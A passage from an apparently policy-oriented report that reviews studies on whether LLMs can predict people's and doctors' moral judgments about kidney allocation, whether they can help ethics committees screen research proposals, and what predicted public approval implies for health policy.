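### LLMs with the same kidneys

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether LLMs could predict people's answers better than a weighted sum. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in words. Three LLMs, two of them small, used each person's explanations and earlier answers to predict that person's answers to ten further questions. The LLMs were right 65% to 73% of the time, compared with 82% for the weighted sum. Giving the LLMs each person's estimated weights as well raised their accuracy to between 72% and 79%, still below that of the weighted sum alone.

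LLMs given no data on the people they stand in for differ from them in more basic ways. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on several sets of kidney dilemmas, including the 28 pairs from the kidney-exchange survey. All the models agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two, but they differed on those in the middle, whose features conflict. People gave age somewhat more weight than drinking, and many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People traded these considerations off, and would sometimes pick a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

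The models also showed far less disagreement than people did. Across 14 other dilemmas, 17% of human answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked each LLM the same questions 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers differed from its usual choice. Adding an option to flip a coin did little to change this, since people used it regularly and the LLMs hardly ever did.

Further training on human decisions improved the models' predictions. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people. The best model, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters, had predicted 58% of the same people's other decisions before fine-tuning and predicted 77% afterward. A decision tree, which is a much older and simpler model, reached 78% on the same data. A department that has collected thousands of real decisions may as well fit a model whose workings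 it can inspect, such as a decision tree.

Fine-tuning also taught the LLMs to choose a coin flip, but mostly in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted to flip. A department that checked only the overall rate of indecision would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

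### When the models prefer a lottery

A later study found the opposite error. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) asked 12 LLMs which of two patients should get a kidney when one had a history of drinking, smoking or drug use, a question people had answered in an earlier study. Seven of the LLMs were tested both with and without extended reasoning. In the earlier study, 68% of people chose the patient with no such history, 3% chose the other patient, and the rest left it to chance. The LLMs chose the patient with no such history only 9% of the time with extended reasoning and 25% without it. Otherwise, they nearly always chose a random draw.

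The LLMs rated patients' responsibility for their harmful behaviour about as high as people did, averaging 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5 compared with 4.42. But they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as much more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it usually noted the patient's responsibility but rejected it as a basis for allocation, citing equal treatment.

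LLMs rejected a coin flip in one study but strongly preferred one in another, by Hosseini and colleagues. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the wording was responsible by offering "flip a coin" instead of a random decision, and the preference for chance remained. They attribute it to their scenario, in which the two patients differed only in past behaviour and the medical effects of that behaviour were equal, so the only difference between the patients was one the models would not act on. In the other study, the patients also differed in age or dependants.

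One model, Llama 4 Scout, was harsher than the human participants. It gave the kidney almost exclusively to the patient with no history of harmful behaviour and never chose at random. A department that simulated the public with Llama 4 Scout, or with most of the other models, would get public opinion badly wrong. It would conclude from Llama 4 Scout that everyone wants to penalise drinkers, and from most of the others that almost nobody does.

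### Twenty-five doctors and one model

A department might also want to predict doctors' judgment. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. They gave the cases once to 25 US physicians and ten times to each of 12 LLMs.

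In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, and the typical split was about 18 to 7. A typical LLM gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. An LLM's answers varied no more on the cases that divided physicians than on the others (the average correlation was −0.005), so its consistency doesn't indicate whether physicians agree.

This consistency largely held when the researchers paraphrased the cases, which changed fewer than 9% of the three LLMs' answers. Reversing the values at stake changed 23%. The LLMs' written explanations usually included considerations on both sides, so a reader could easily mistake a fixed verdict for a balanced one.

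Models give consistent answers, but an individual doctor probably does too, and asking one model ten times is not like asking ten doctors. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each physician and model gave to patient autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and justice. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, and another panel might differ. The concern is that if a whole health system adopts one model, the same priorities will apply to every patient, whereas patients of 25 doctors encounter 25 sets of priorities and can seek a second opinion.

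### People change their answers

All these comparisons assume that people's answers stay the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people about the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the order of the patients and features so that participants would be less likely to recognise a repeated case.

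In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, answers to easy cases were over 99% stable. In three controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, and 47 of the 52 changed an answer at least once. In one of these cases, people chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, and a patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They changed their answers most often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own weighting of these factors.

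Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Models trained on a single person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For the least stable group, the models also mostly got worse over time.

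These results limit how accurately a model can predict people's answers. If someone gives their usual answer to a case 86% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will mispredict about 14% of their answers to that case. Some of the error that researchers attribute to models therefore comes from people answering inconsistently.

Random changes in people's answers do less damage to public policy than they seem to, because they partly cancel. Suppose 60% of people lean towards patient A, and everyone answers against their leaning 14% of the time. A survey will then find 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57% for A, which is still a majority, though a smaller one. Changes that come from thinking about the question are much more worrying, because a one-off survey would then record opinions that people are about to abandon. Some participants in the larger study came to rely on fewer features over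 time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

### Reasons that a weight leaves out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans while they decided between kidney patients. Four changed their minds about which features were relevant as they talked, and six were unsure of their judgments. Half used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. One saw no difference between a patient with one child and a patient with two, because the suffering would be enormous either way. Several counted waiting time only after about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A weighted sum gives every extra child or year of waiting the same importance.

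This criticism is correct, but it matters much less for prediction than for justification. The weighted sum still beat the LLMs on hearts, and it can approximate a threshold well enough in most cases. But it would give the same negative weight to drinking for people with different reasons. Some interviewees counted past drinking against a patient because they took it as a sign that the patient would mistreat the new kidney too. Others thought that people who had ignored a warning should bear the consequences. A transplant agency could defend the first reason if the medical evidence supported it, but the second is a judgment of blame, and no one can tell from the weight alone which reason the agency is acting on.

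### Matching a preference does not make it usable

For any predicted preference, an agency has to decide separately whether the prediction is accurate and whether it may base policy on the preference. The answers differ for preferences about drinking, age and disability.

People strongly favor other patients over heavy drinkers, and most LLMs in the study by Hosseini and colleagues failed to predict this. But professional guidance rejects the preference. The American Medical Association's ethics code says that allocation should not depend on how far patients contributed to their own illness, and Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors not to refuse or delay treatment for that reason. The law varies more, since alcohol dependence can count as a disability under US law but is excluded by British equality law. An LLM that chose at random between a heavy drinker and another patient would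 predict public preferences badly but follow the profession's rules fairly well. Training it to match the public better would make its advice worse by those rules. Doctors can still consider drinking as evidence about how long a transplant will last, but they need data on transplants for that rather than a survey of the public.

People favour younger patients, and LLMs mostly do too, though sometimes too rigidly. The law allows some use of age. Britain's Equality Act 2010 permits different treatment by age if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, and US law on federally funded programmes also has exceptions. US kidney policy already takes some account of age, as Freedman and colleagues note. Since the law doesn't settle the question, public views can properly have some influence. But a single weight on age would hide the interviewees' disagreement about what age stood for.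 Many used it as a stand-in for years of life gained, others worried about discrimination, and two would have lowered the priority only of patients much older than the rest.

**Disability.** Wilkinson and colleagues found a preference in Britain for non-disabled patients, but hospitals can't act on it, however accurately a model predicts it. The Equality Act allows no justification for treating someone worse directly because of a disability, and US law forbids disability discrimination in federally funded healthcare. Doctors may consider whether a condition makes treatment less likely to work for a particular patient, but not whether the patient's life seems less worth saving. It is easy to break these rules by accident. In March 2020, England's health guidance body, NICE, recommended using a frailty score to help decide which COVID-19 patients should go to intensive care. Disability groups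 objected, and within days NICE told hospitals not to use the score for people with learning disabilities, autism or stable long-term disabilities.

A model can still take disability into account when the questionnaire doesn't mention it. Both studies of changing answers described patients partly by how many hours a week they could work after a transplant, which is close to a measure of disability. Most of the interviewees considered work hours irrelevant or unfair, but Dickerson and colleagues found that LLMs gave them more weight than people did. A department that let an LLM score its patients could therefore introduce a form of disability discrimination that the public never asked for.

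Asking the public which features are acceptable is no safeguard either. In the kidney-exchange project, a feature qualified if more people wanted it considered than wanted it ignored. Criminal record passed this test by nine mentions to four, and dropped out only because other features were more popular. Such a filter can't catch a prejudice that most people share, so lawyers, clinicians and the people at risk of discrimination need to remove unacceptable features before anyone collects preferences. (Whether policymakers should also correct lawful preferences that rest on bias or ignorance is a harder question.)

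### Uses that the evidence supports

Tie-breaking is the best-supported use, provided that the weights come from real people's choices and the algorithm maximizes the number of transplants first. A kidney exchange would also have to repeat some questions on different days and drop any ranking that depended on answers people kept changing. If it applied the legal and professional limits to the three features in the kidney-exchange survey, it would drop drinking, leave skin cancer to doctors, who know the prognosis, and keep only age, which would need open debate. The resulting rule would consider much less than the one in the simulation, and some exchanges might reasonably prefer to break ties by lottery or waiting time.

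Models can also help a department find questions that divide the public, but the kind of model matters. A choice model fitted to human answers shows directly that people split 60 to 40 between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker. Asking an LLM the same question repeatedly and looking for variation in its answers is nearly useless, as the comparison with physicians showed. Asking an LLM to estimate how much people disagree works moderately well on general moral scenarios, but nobody has shown that it works for organ allocation.

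An accurate prediction can be useful even when an agency is right not to follow it. If about two-thirds of people would give a kidney to a patient who never drank heavily over one who did, an agency that treats the two equally should expect to defend its policy and can prepare a public explanation in advance.

The evidence doesn't support using an LLM's predictions to rank actual patients. The models disagree with people most in contested cases, where a ranking would make the most difference, and their outputs don't reliably show which cases are contested.

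## Can AI screen research proposals for ethical problems?

Ethics committees make contested moral judgments, but they also spend much of their time reading. Research protocols, the documents that set out how a study will run, often fill hundreds of pages and sometimes thousands, according to a committee chair writing in The Conversation. Some of the problems in them are plain omissions, such as a consent form that leaves out a known side effect. An LLM could help find these without predicting anyone's moral judgment.

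### What a committee decides

Before approving a study, a committee checks that it is legal, that its design is sound enough to justify putting people at risk, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that participants can give informed consent without pressure. According to the chair, the committee most often asks for more information and a few changes.

American boards first sort applications by risk. Exempt studies need little review, one or two members usually handle expedited ones, and the full board discusses the rest. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that very similar studies can end up in different groups. If the health department submitted its ventilator survey, one board might exempt it because it is an anonymous questionnaire, while another might send it to the full board because some respondents will have watched a relative die on a ventilator.

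Committees also differ in how they write their reviews. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes Japanese boards where a reviewer's entire comment may be "no issues", and others that go through the aims, design and risks in order. Few committees have a searchable record of past decisions, so members can contradict them unknowingly.

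*IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (Feldman, Devine and Merrill, 2026) reports that full-board reviews at Boston University's medical campus took a median of 22 days in the third quarter of 2026, though one took 109. Two-thirds of the 122 new submissions were exempt studies, which took a median of seven days, all spent in the board's own office. A tool that only helped staff sort and check simple applications would therefore affect most of the caseload. Researchers cause some of the delay by sending in incomplete forms or filling the participants' leaflet with jargon.

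### How Chat-IRB would work

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that each committee should have its own LLM, built in six steps.

1. Collect past applications, decision letters, minutes, the committee's questions to researchers, local policies and the relevant law.
2. Choose a general LLM. A small open model can run on the institution's own computers, which helps to keep applications confidential.
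3. Train it further (fine-tuning), first on the general literature and regulations, then on this committee's own procedures and past decisions.
4. Add retrieval. Software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the LLM can look up the closest rule or precedent before it answers.
5. Test it, partly by comparing its output with what people decided in similar cases.
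6. After launch, compare its first assessment of each application with the committee's final decision, and use the differences to train it again.

Fine-tuning (step 3) changes how the LLM tends to respond, and its answers are hard to trace to particular past decisions. Retrieval (step 4) produces a document that a member can read. If the law changes, staff can replace the document without retraining the model.

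The committee could use the finished system at four points. When the ventilator survey arrived, the LLM would check that the application was complete, suggest whether it was exempt, and perhaps flag that the information sheet gave no helpline for distressed respondents. It would then draft a report that summarised the study, cited precedents and offered a tentative view of risks and benefits. During the discussion, members could ask the LLM questions. If they decided to require a counsellor on call, a consistency check might find a similar survey that the committee had approved with only a helpline, and prompt members to justify the difference. People would still make the difficult judgments and the final decision.

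### Learning from past decisions

An LLM trained on a committee's past decisions learns to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that if past reviews paid little attention to some group, the LLM may learn to overlook it too. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) adds that some social scientists suspect biomedical committees of being biased against qualitative methods such as long interviews, and that an LLM trained on such a committee's decisions would learn the same bias.

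Suppose a committee has sent back 60% of interview studies but only 20% of questionnaire studies with the same risks. The LLM learns this bias, and Step 5 counts it as accuracy because the LLM's output matches the committee's decisions. When the committee first treats the two kinds of study alike, the consistency check flags the decision as inconsistent.

Step 6 is meant to catch such errors, but committee members have already read the LLM's assessment when they make their decision. If they tend to go along with it, the differences between its assessments and their decisions shrink, and the audit results look better even though the LLM hasn't improved. A committee could avoid this by having members write down their own views of some applications before seeing the LLM's.

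The training material in step 1 also consists mostly of what researchers planned and what the committee thought of it. A decision letter would show that the committee approved a survey, but not that the survey later upset 40 people. To train the LLM to recognize mistaken approvals, the committee would have to collect complaints and reports of harm and link them to its decisions.

On the other hand, a searchable record would let somebody discover the gap between 60% and 20%, which such a committee could currently miss for years. The committee could get this benefit from the database alone, without letting an LLM assess anything.

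### Reading and checking

The simplest test is whether an LLM can report what a document contains. Fukataki and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o extract key facts from Japanese clinical research documents, ten times for each item. Both models were right every time about the study's design, risks and benefits. GPT-4o fully captured the aims and background in eight runs out of ten, and GPT-4 in three. In one error, a model wrote "trastuzumab", a cancer drug, instead of "trastuzumab BS", a biosimilar (close copy) of that drug.

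Those results came from detailed instructions about where to look and what to extract. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o listed three to eight benefits to participants, while the detailed prompt produced the same two every time. The longer lists included compensation for health risks and protection of personal information, which are safeguards rather than reasons to take part. A committee that weighed risks against such a list would judge the study too favorably. One person marked all the answers, and the researchers did not compare the model with a human committee.

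*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a similar test in Britain. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot 32 standard questions about the participant information sheets in six clinical trial applications. The questions included whether the sheet defined its acronyms and whether it told people why they had been invited. Two reviewers scored the answers without knowing which model had produced them, and Claude was the most accurate. These are good tasks for an LLM because anyone can check an answer against the sheet in a minute.

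*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a use of AI closer to a committee's routine work, though for animal research. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used OpenAI and Google models to screen proposals for common errors before human experts reviewed them all. The models' average precision was 80% or higher, but they had trouble with tables, such as those that classify drugs or levels of pain.

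Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real. If a model flags 50 errors and 40 are real, its precision is 80% whether the proposals contained 40 errors or 400. With that precision, staff would waste little time on false alarms, but a committee that wanted to read proposals less carefully would need to know how many errors the model missed.

### Spotting ethical problems

Noticing that a study is ethically troubling is harder than checking a form. In an early study by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, four LLMs each found several of the issues in seven case studies but missed important ones. Grohmann notes that the models could usually supply a missing point when the researchers asked a follow-up question, such as how the consent form should be designed. Such questions only help a user who already suspects what is missing.

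The same two researchers later gave three chatbots ten scenarios about IRB work. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* reported that the chatbots effectively identified conflicts of interest, vulnerable groups and violations of good practice. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues object that the study did not evaluate the quality of the answers, that the risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and that no chatbot dealt consistently with quorum, the rule about which members must be present for a decision to count. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a chatbot can identify a conflict of interest without giving useful advice about it.

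Grohmann built the website EthicAlly for social scientists in Austria. It sends a proposal to Claude Sonnet 4 with detailed instructions and returns a report with a risk score from 1 to 5. Claude wrote the first version of the instructions. To test the system, Grohmann had ChatGPT write 25 fictional proposals, each with a particular ethical problem, and for some told ChatGPT to hide the problem as if to deceive a committee. In one proposal, a surgeon planned to interview patients on his own ward. The consent procedure looked adequate, but patients who depend on a surgeon for their care may not feel free to refuse him. EthicAlly flagged this problem and gave the study the worst score.

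It found the intended problem in 24 of the 25 proposals. The exception was a scheme to encourage homeless people into work, which Grohmann considered an attempt to make them conform and EthicAlly considered harmless. (Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would have agreed with EthicAlly.)

This is a good result, but every proposal had a problem, so a program that objected to everything would have scored 25 out of 25. EthicAlly's report on the surgeon listed six issues, and a longer list is more likely to include the intended one. The test would be more informative if half of the proposals had been sound. Grohmann acknowledges that EthicAlly tends to be cautious about vulnerable groups, and is planning larger tests with proposals written by people.

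Many other tools are much worse than these prototypes. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues cite a preliminary review of 42 ChatGPT-based applications for preparing IRB submissions. Only four had any special training for this, and only five could describe what an IRB does, what it reviews and what informed consent normally requires. Some products also offer to review applications, but as of January 2026 nobody had published an assessment of how well they do it.

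### When two ethicists disagree

In the most revealing test, *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj used a single proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online. Two experienced ethicists reviewed it independently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed it five times each, with nearly the same instructions.

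| Issue raised | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o reports (of 5) | Claude reports (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability of children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bias in the data | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Justification for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in choosing subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Whether this is human-subjects research | 1 | 0 | 0 |
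| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first ethicist raised five issues and the second raised ten, but only three were on both lists, making 12 distinct issues in total. The average LLM report included 5.9 of the second ethicist's ten issues, while the first ethicist raised three of them. It also included 3.2 of the first ethicist's five issues, while the second ethicist raised three. On this proposal, the average LLM report matched each ethicist's list at least as well as the other ethicist did.

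Part of that agreement came from the instructions, which listed common categories of concern, including consent, privacy and vulnerable groups. The LLMs reliably raised those concerns. The two issues that no LLM raised were not on the list. One important omission was whether collecting public videos counts as research on human subjects. If it doesn't, the ethics committee may have no say over it.

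Hey and colleagues also warn against counting issues. The right review of a sound proposal might raise none, whereas every LLM report raised between six and nine. They suspect that this reflects the usual length of an LLM's answer more than anything in the proposal. (The university's real board had already granted the study exempt status.)

The standard for a correct review therefore depends on the question. There is a right answer to whether the information sheet gives a contact number, but not in the same sense to whether the researchers may use a child's video without asking her parents, and Hey and colleagues accept that several different analyses can be credible. For questions like the second, matching past decisions is a poor standard because those decisions may have been wrong, and matching one ethicist is not much better. It would be more useful to mix the issues raised by people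 and by LLMs, hide who raised which, and ask several ethicists whether each issue is valid and important enough to change the study. An LLM that regularly added a valid issue the committee had missed would be useful even if its full list matched nobody else's.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer reading errors, but a better model doesn't resolve the ethicists' disagreement about which standard to apply.

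### Over-reliance, lost skills and speed

Critics worry most that committee members will stop thinking for themselves once an LLM has given them a confidently worded report. To address this, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest training members to question the output, printing reminders that it may be wrong, setting rules for when human judgment takes precedence, and telling researchers and the public that the committee uses an LLM.

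Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues reply that involving a person does not guarantee much. They cite retracted papers whose AI-generated errors had got past authors, editors and reviewers. This objection is strong, because a busy reviewer can easily ignore a reminder at the top of a report. The committee chair in The Conversation argues that AI can analyse a protocol while humans still decide what to do about it. But a member who reads a two-page summary instead of a 300-page protocol is basing that decision on what the LLM included. A proponent of Chat-IRB accepts, in an online commentary on it, that the more ambitious uses would inevitably influence a committee's decisions.

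A better safeguard is to have people finish their review before an LLM looks for issues they overlooked. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues are more comfortable with this use. The LLM could then add to the reviewers' list of issues without replacing their reading of the proposal. But this would save almost no time, and saving time was the main reason for wanting an LLM.

Researchers, like reviewers, could lose skills. Filling in the application is supposed to make them think about what might go wrong, but they can now have an LLM write it. Hey and colleagues consider this a low risk because they think most researchers already do little ethical thinking, though they accept that only evidence can settle the question. Grohmann expects tools such as EthicAlly to teach people who have no ethicist to ask, including junior researchers whose seniors regard ethics review as a nuisance. Both could be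 right about different users. A student who reads EthicAlly's objection to the surgeon's study may learn more than one who pastes in a finished ethics statement.

If the same company's model both writes and reviews an application, it may also rate its own style too highly and miss the same problems in review that it missed in writing. A researcher could even run revised drafts through the committee's tool until it raised no more objections. EthicAlly detected the deceptions in Grohmann's test, but ChatGPT wrote those in a single attempt, with no chance to revise them after each rejection.

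Review boards also face pressure over costs. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues cite annual IRB budgets from about $295,000 to $2.5 million, and one leading American centre told them it spent around $4.5 million in 2024. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports a concern that commercial boards will use LLMs to put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues by contrast that university boards face too little pressure to perform, because academics are steered to their own institution's board even though US rules would let them use any compliant one.

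Giving researchers more choice of boards would probably make boards faster, but researchers can judge a board's speed much more easily than how well it protects participants, who have no say in the choice. Proponents answer that LLMs will free reviewers to spend longer on complex and risky studies. That would be a gain, but an institution could equally use the savings to employ fewer reviewers, and Chat-IRB's design does not prevent this. A board that adopts an LLM could at least publish how many hours its members spend on high-risk studies before and after adopting it.

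### How would the participants feel?

A study can satisfy the rules and still appall the people in it. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of about 689,000 users without asking them first. It showed some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones to find out whether moods spread online. Cornell University's IRB concluded that the project fell outside the university's human research protection programme because Facebook had run the experiment itself. Many people were furious when the results came out in 2014.

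Checking the protocol against Cornell's rules would not have predicted that reaction, but asking people might have. Later in 2014, Stuart Schechter and Cristian Bravo-Lillo used what they called ethical-response surveys to study why people disapproved of the Facebook experiment and other controversial studies, which they described to members of the public. A committee could use the same method before a study begins to see which versions people would accept, such as one that hides cheerful posts, one that hides only gloomy posts, and one that asks permission.

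This is a prediction problem like those in earlier sections, and an LLM could attempt it in minutes. The tests above all used the LLM as a reviewer, not as a participant, so they can't show whether simulated participants would anticipate real objections. The Facebook experiment would be a poor first test, because an LLM's training data presumably includes a great deal about the outrage. A fair test would need new studies and new answers from people.

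One argument for trying is that committees already use their members' judgment as a proxy for respondents' reactions. When members discuss whether questions about dying patients will upset respondents, they are usually guessing, and most of them are not much like the respondents. Some committees hear from patient groups, but not about every survey. A simulated participant could at least suggest something the members had not considered. If an LLM answering as a recent widow objects to the phrase "withdraw the ventilator", the department can ask a few bereaved people about the wording before it surveys a thousand.

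Accepting reassurance from a model would be much riskier, because digital twins can be better informed than the people they represent, and simulated samples often leave out rare answers. The few people who would object may be the ones the study would hurt most.

### Emergency research without consent

Paramedics who treat a patient in cardiac arrest can't ask the patient for consent to a trial. A US regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, allows some emergency trials without consent. Among other conditions, the patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. The regulation also requires consultation with representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come. Before the trial starts, the public must have access to its plans, risks and expected benefits.

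Simulated residents could help researchers write a clearer leaflet and prepare better answers for the consultation. Their responses might show that "exception from informed consent" sounds like permission to experiment on unconscious people. They might also include questions that real residents are likely to ask, such as why the trial is in their neighbourhood and how to opt out.

They would still have to hold the meeting, because simulated residents represent nobody and would not satisfy the regulation, however many there were. Simulated residents also could not supply facts that no one has written down, for example that people in one district avoid the trial hospital because of how it treated a local family. The simulation is also likely to be less accurate if many residents are poor or left school early, judging by Ratto's results for those groups.

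Consultation also tells residents that a trial is coming, so they can act on that information. It doesn't give the community a vote or let its representatives consent for patients, but some emergency trials offer bracelets to people who object, so that paramedics know to leave them out. If researchers consulted a simulation of residents instead, a resident who never heard about the trial wouldn't know to ask for a bracelet.

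## Does knowing what people would judge tell us what policy is right?

Suppose the health department obtains a perfect model. It predicts without error how every adult in the country would judge the draft triage policy, and 70% of them would approve of using age to break ties. The department still has to decide whether to use age. To get from the prediction to a decision, it needs an argument like this:

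1. Most people would approve of the policy.
2. If most people would approve of a policy, it is morally permissible.
3. Therefore, the policy is morally permissible.

The model only predicts whether most people would approve of a policy. To conclude that the policy is permissible, we also need the moral claim that majority approval makes a policy permissible. People usually leave this claim unstated, and as it stands it is false. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. A perfect model might well predict that most people there would approve of a rule that put Roma patients last, and by this claim the rule would be permissible.

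There are at least four more careful answers to what public approval shows, and each gives a proxy a different job.

### Approval has no authority over moral truth

People who approve of giving younger patients priority have reasons, for example that a younger patient has lived fewer years. How strongly those reasons support the policy doesn't depend on how many people accept them. Someone who lists the reasons for the policy and then adds that 70% of people approve has therefore counted the same reasons twice.

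Talat and colleagues argue that it is a category error to treat the average of people's moral judgments like the average of their guesses about an ox's weight. In a famous contest, the average guess came very close to the true weight. That worked because the ox had a weight that a scale could check, and they argue that morality has no comparable measure. Majorities once accepted slavery, and people who disagreed with them changed that.

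On this view, a proxy can describe public opinion and suggest objections for the department to consider on their merits. Its accuracy hardly matters when it is used to suggest objections. If a simulated response includes the objection that the age rule would also apply to 60-year-olds in excellent health, that objection is equally good whether 2% or 80% of real people would raise it.

### Approval is evidence

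The department's officials can also be wrong about a policy's merits, and other people's judgments are one way to find out. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) argue in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that experts sometimes learn from the public, whose moral concerns can be valid even when they differ from the experts' own.

The strongest form of this view comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result in voting theory. Suppose 1,001 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If each person has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. The theorem can't show whether members of the public are more likely to be right or wrong about age and ventilators. It also assumes that people judge independently, which they don't when they share a prejudice or read the same newspaper.

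A majority's judgment is better evidence when people understand the facts, have nothing to gain and reach the same view from different starting points. A 95% majority is also much harder to explain away than a 55% one. The department could use a proxy to flag rules for a second look. If nearly everyone would reject a rule that its committee considers fine, the committee should look at the rule again. LLMs suit this use because they do best where people largely agree. With a real LLM, though, the department has to discount the evidence both because the public may be wrong and because the LLM may be wrong about the public.

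### Approval makes a policy legitimate

People can reasonably disagree about how age should count, and officials have no better claim than anyone else to impose their own answer. If a fair procedure gives everyone an equal say, the losers have a reason to accept the result even if they think it is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented.

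The most plausible reason to give public opinion real weight on a question such as age is that the public can authorise a policy, but this is also where a prediction helps least. An election winner's authority comes from the votes, not from even a perfect forecast of them. Likewise, a department can't claim the public's authorisation because a model predicted that the public would give it. Talat and colleagues call a model that derives moral verdicts from existing opinions "populism without democracy", since it appeals to a majority without giving anyone a chance to take part or argue back.

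Defenders of proxies can fairly reply that officials make hundreds of decisions between elections and already guess what the public would accept. A better guess would make them more responsive, and voters could still remove the minister. On the legitimacy view, a proxy can help officials choose which drafts to put forward and notice when their views differ from the public's. It can't replace the decision of whoever has the authority to adopt a draft, or any consultation the procedure requires. Taking part may also be valuable in itself. Even a real vote has limits, because a majority can't legitimately take away a minority's equal standing.

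### Approval only predicts compliance and protest

An official who rejects all of this still needs to know whether a policy will work. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that a hospital may lose public support if it ignores the public's values. Suppose a new rule gets 5% more years of life from each donated kidney, but so many people find it unfair that donations fall by 8%. Even if the arguments for the rule are good, total years of life gained would fall by about 3.4% (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966).

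If people's judgments matter only as a guide to how they will react to a policy, a perfect proxy could replace asking them, since predicting their reactions doesn't require their consent. But a moral-judgment model predicts what people say about a policy, which may differ from what they do. Someone may call a rule unfair and stay on the donor register, or approve of it in a survey and sue when it denies her mother a kidney. The department would need to check the model against registrations, complaints and lawsuits.

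The larger problem is that this view gives people influence in proportion to the trouble they can cause. A department that looked only at predicted protest would learn to place burdens on people who can't easily protest, such as care-home residents, so it needs one of the other views to recognize when a policy that provokes little protest is still bad.

### Predicting better judgments than people make

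All four answers accept people's judgments as they are, and those judgments are often poor. A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about being woken at 3 a.m. to choose which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, had only minutes to decide, couldn't review the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose that an AI should predict what such a surgeon would decide if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias.

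US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall used this idea in the 1970s when he argued that most Americans supported the death penalty but would reject it if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also draw on the ideal observer tradition in philosophy, which considers how an informed, rational and impartial person would react. They treat those reactions as fallible evidence about right and wrong.

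The method starts with a choice model like those in the kidney experiments. Suppose a surgeon's past choices show that she gives a patient one point for each year they are likely to live with the kidney and one for each year they have waited. She gives three points for having young children and takes off ten for heavy drinking before diagnosis. Without realising it, she also gives two points for living in a wealthy district.

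Patients A and B would each live 12 years with the kidney. A has waited two years and lives in a wealthy district. B has waited four years, has young children and used to drink heavily. The surgeon picks A, and the researchers then correct her judgment (the numbers are invented, but the steps follow the proposal):

| Step | Correction | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own judgment | None | 16 | 9 |
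| Bias | Remove the points for a wealthy district | 14 | 9 |
| Ignorance | Cut the drinking penalty from 10 to 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Confusion | Cut the drinking penalty from 6 to 4 | 14 | 15 |

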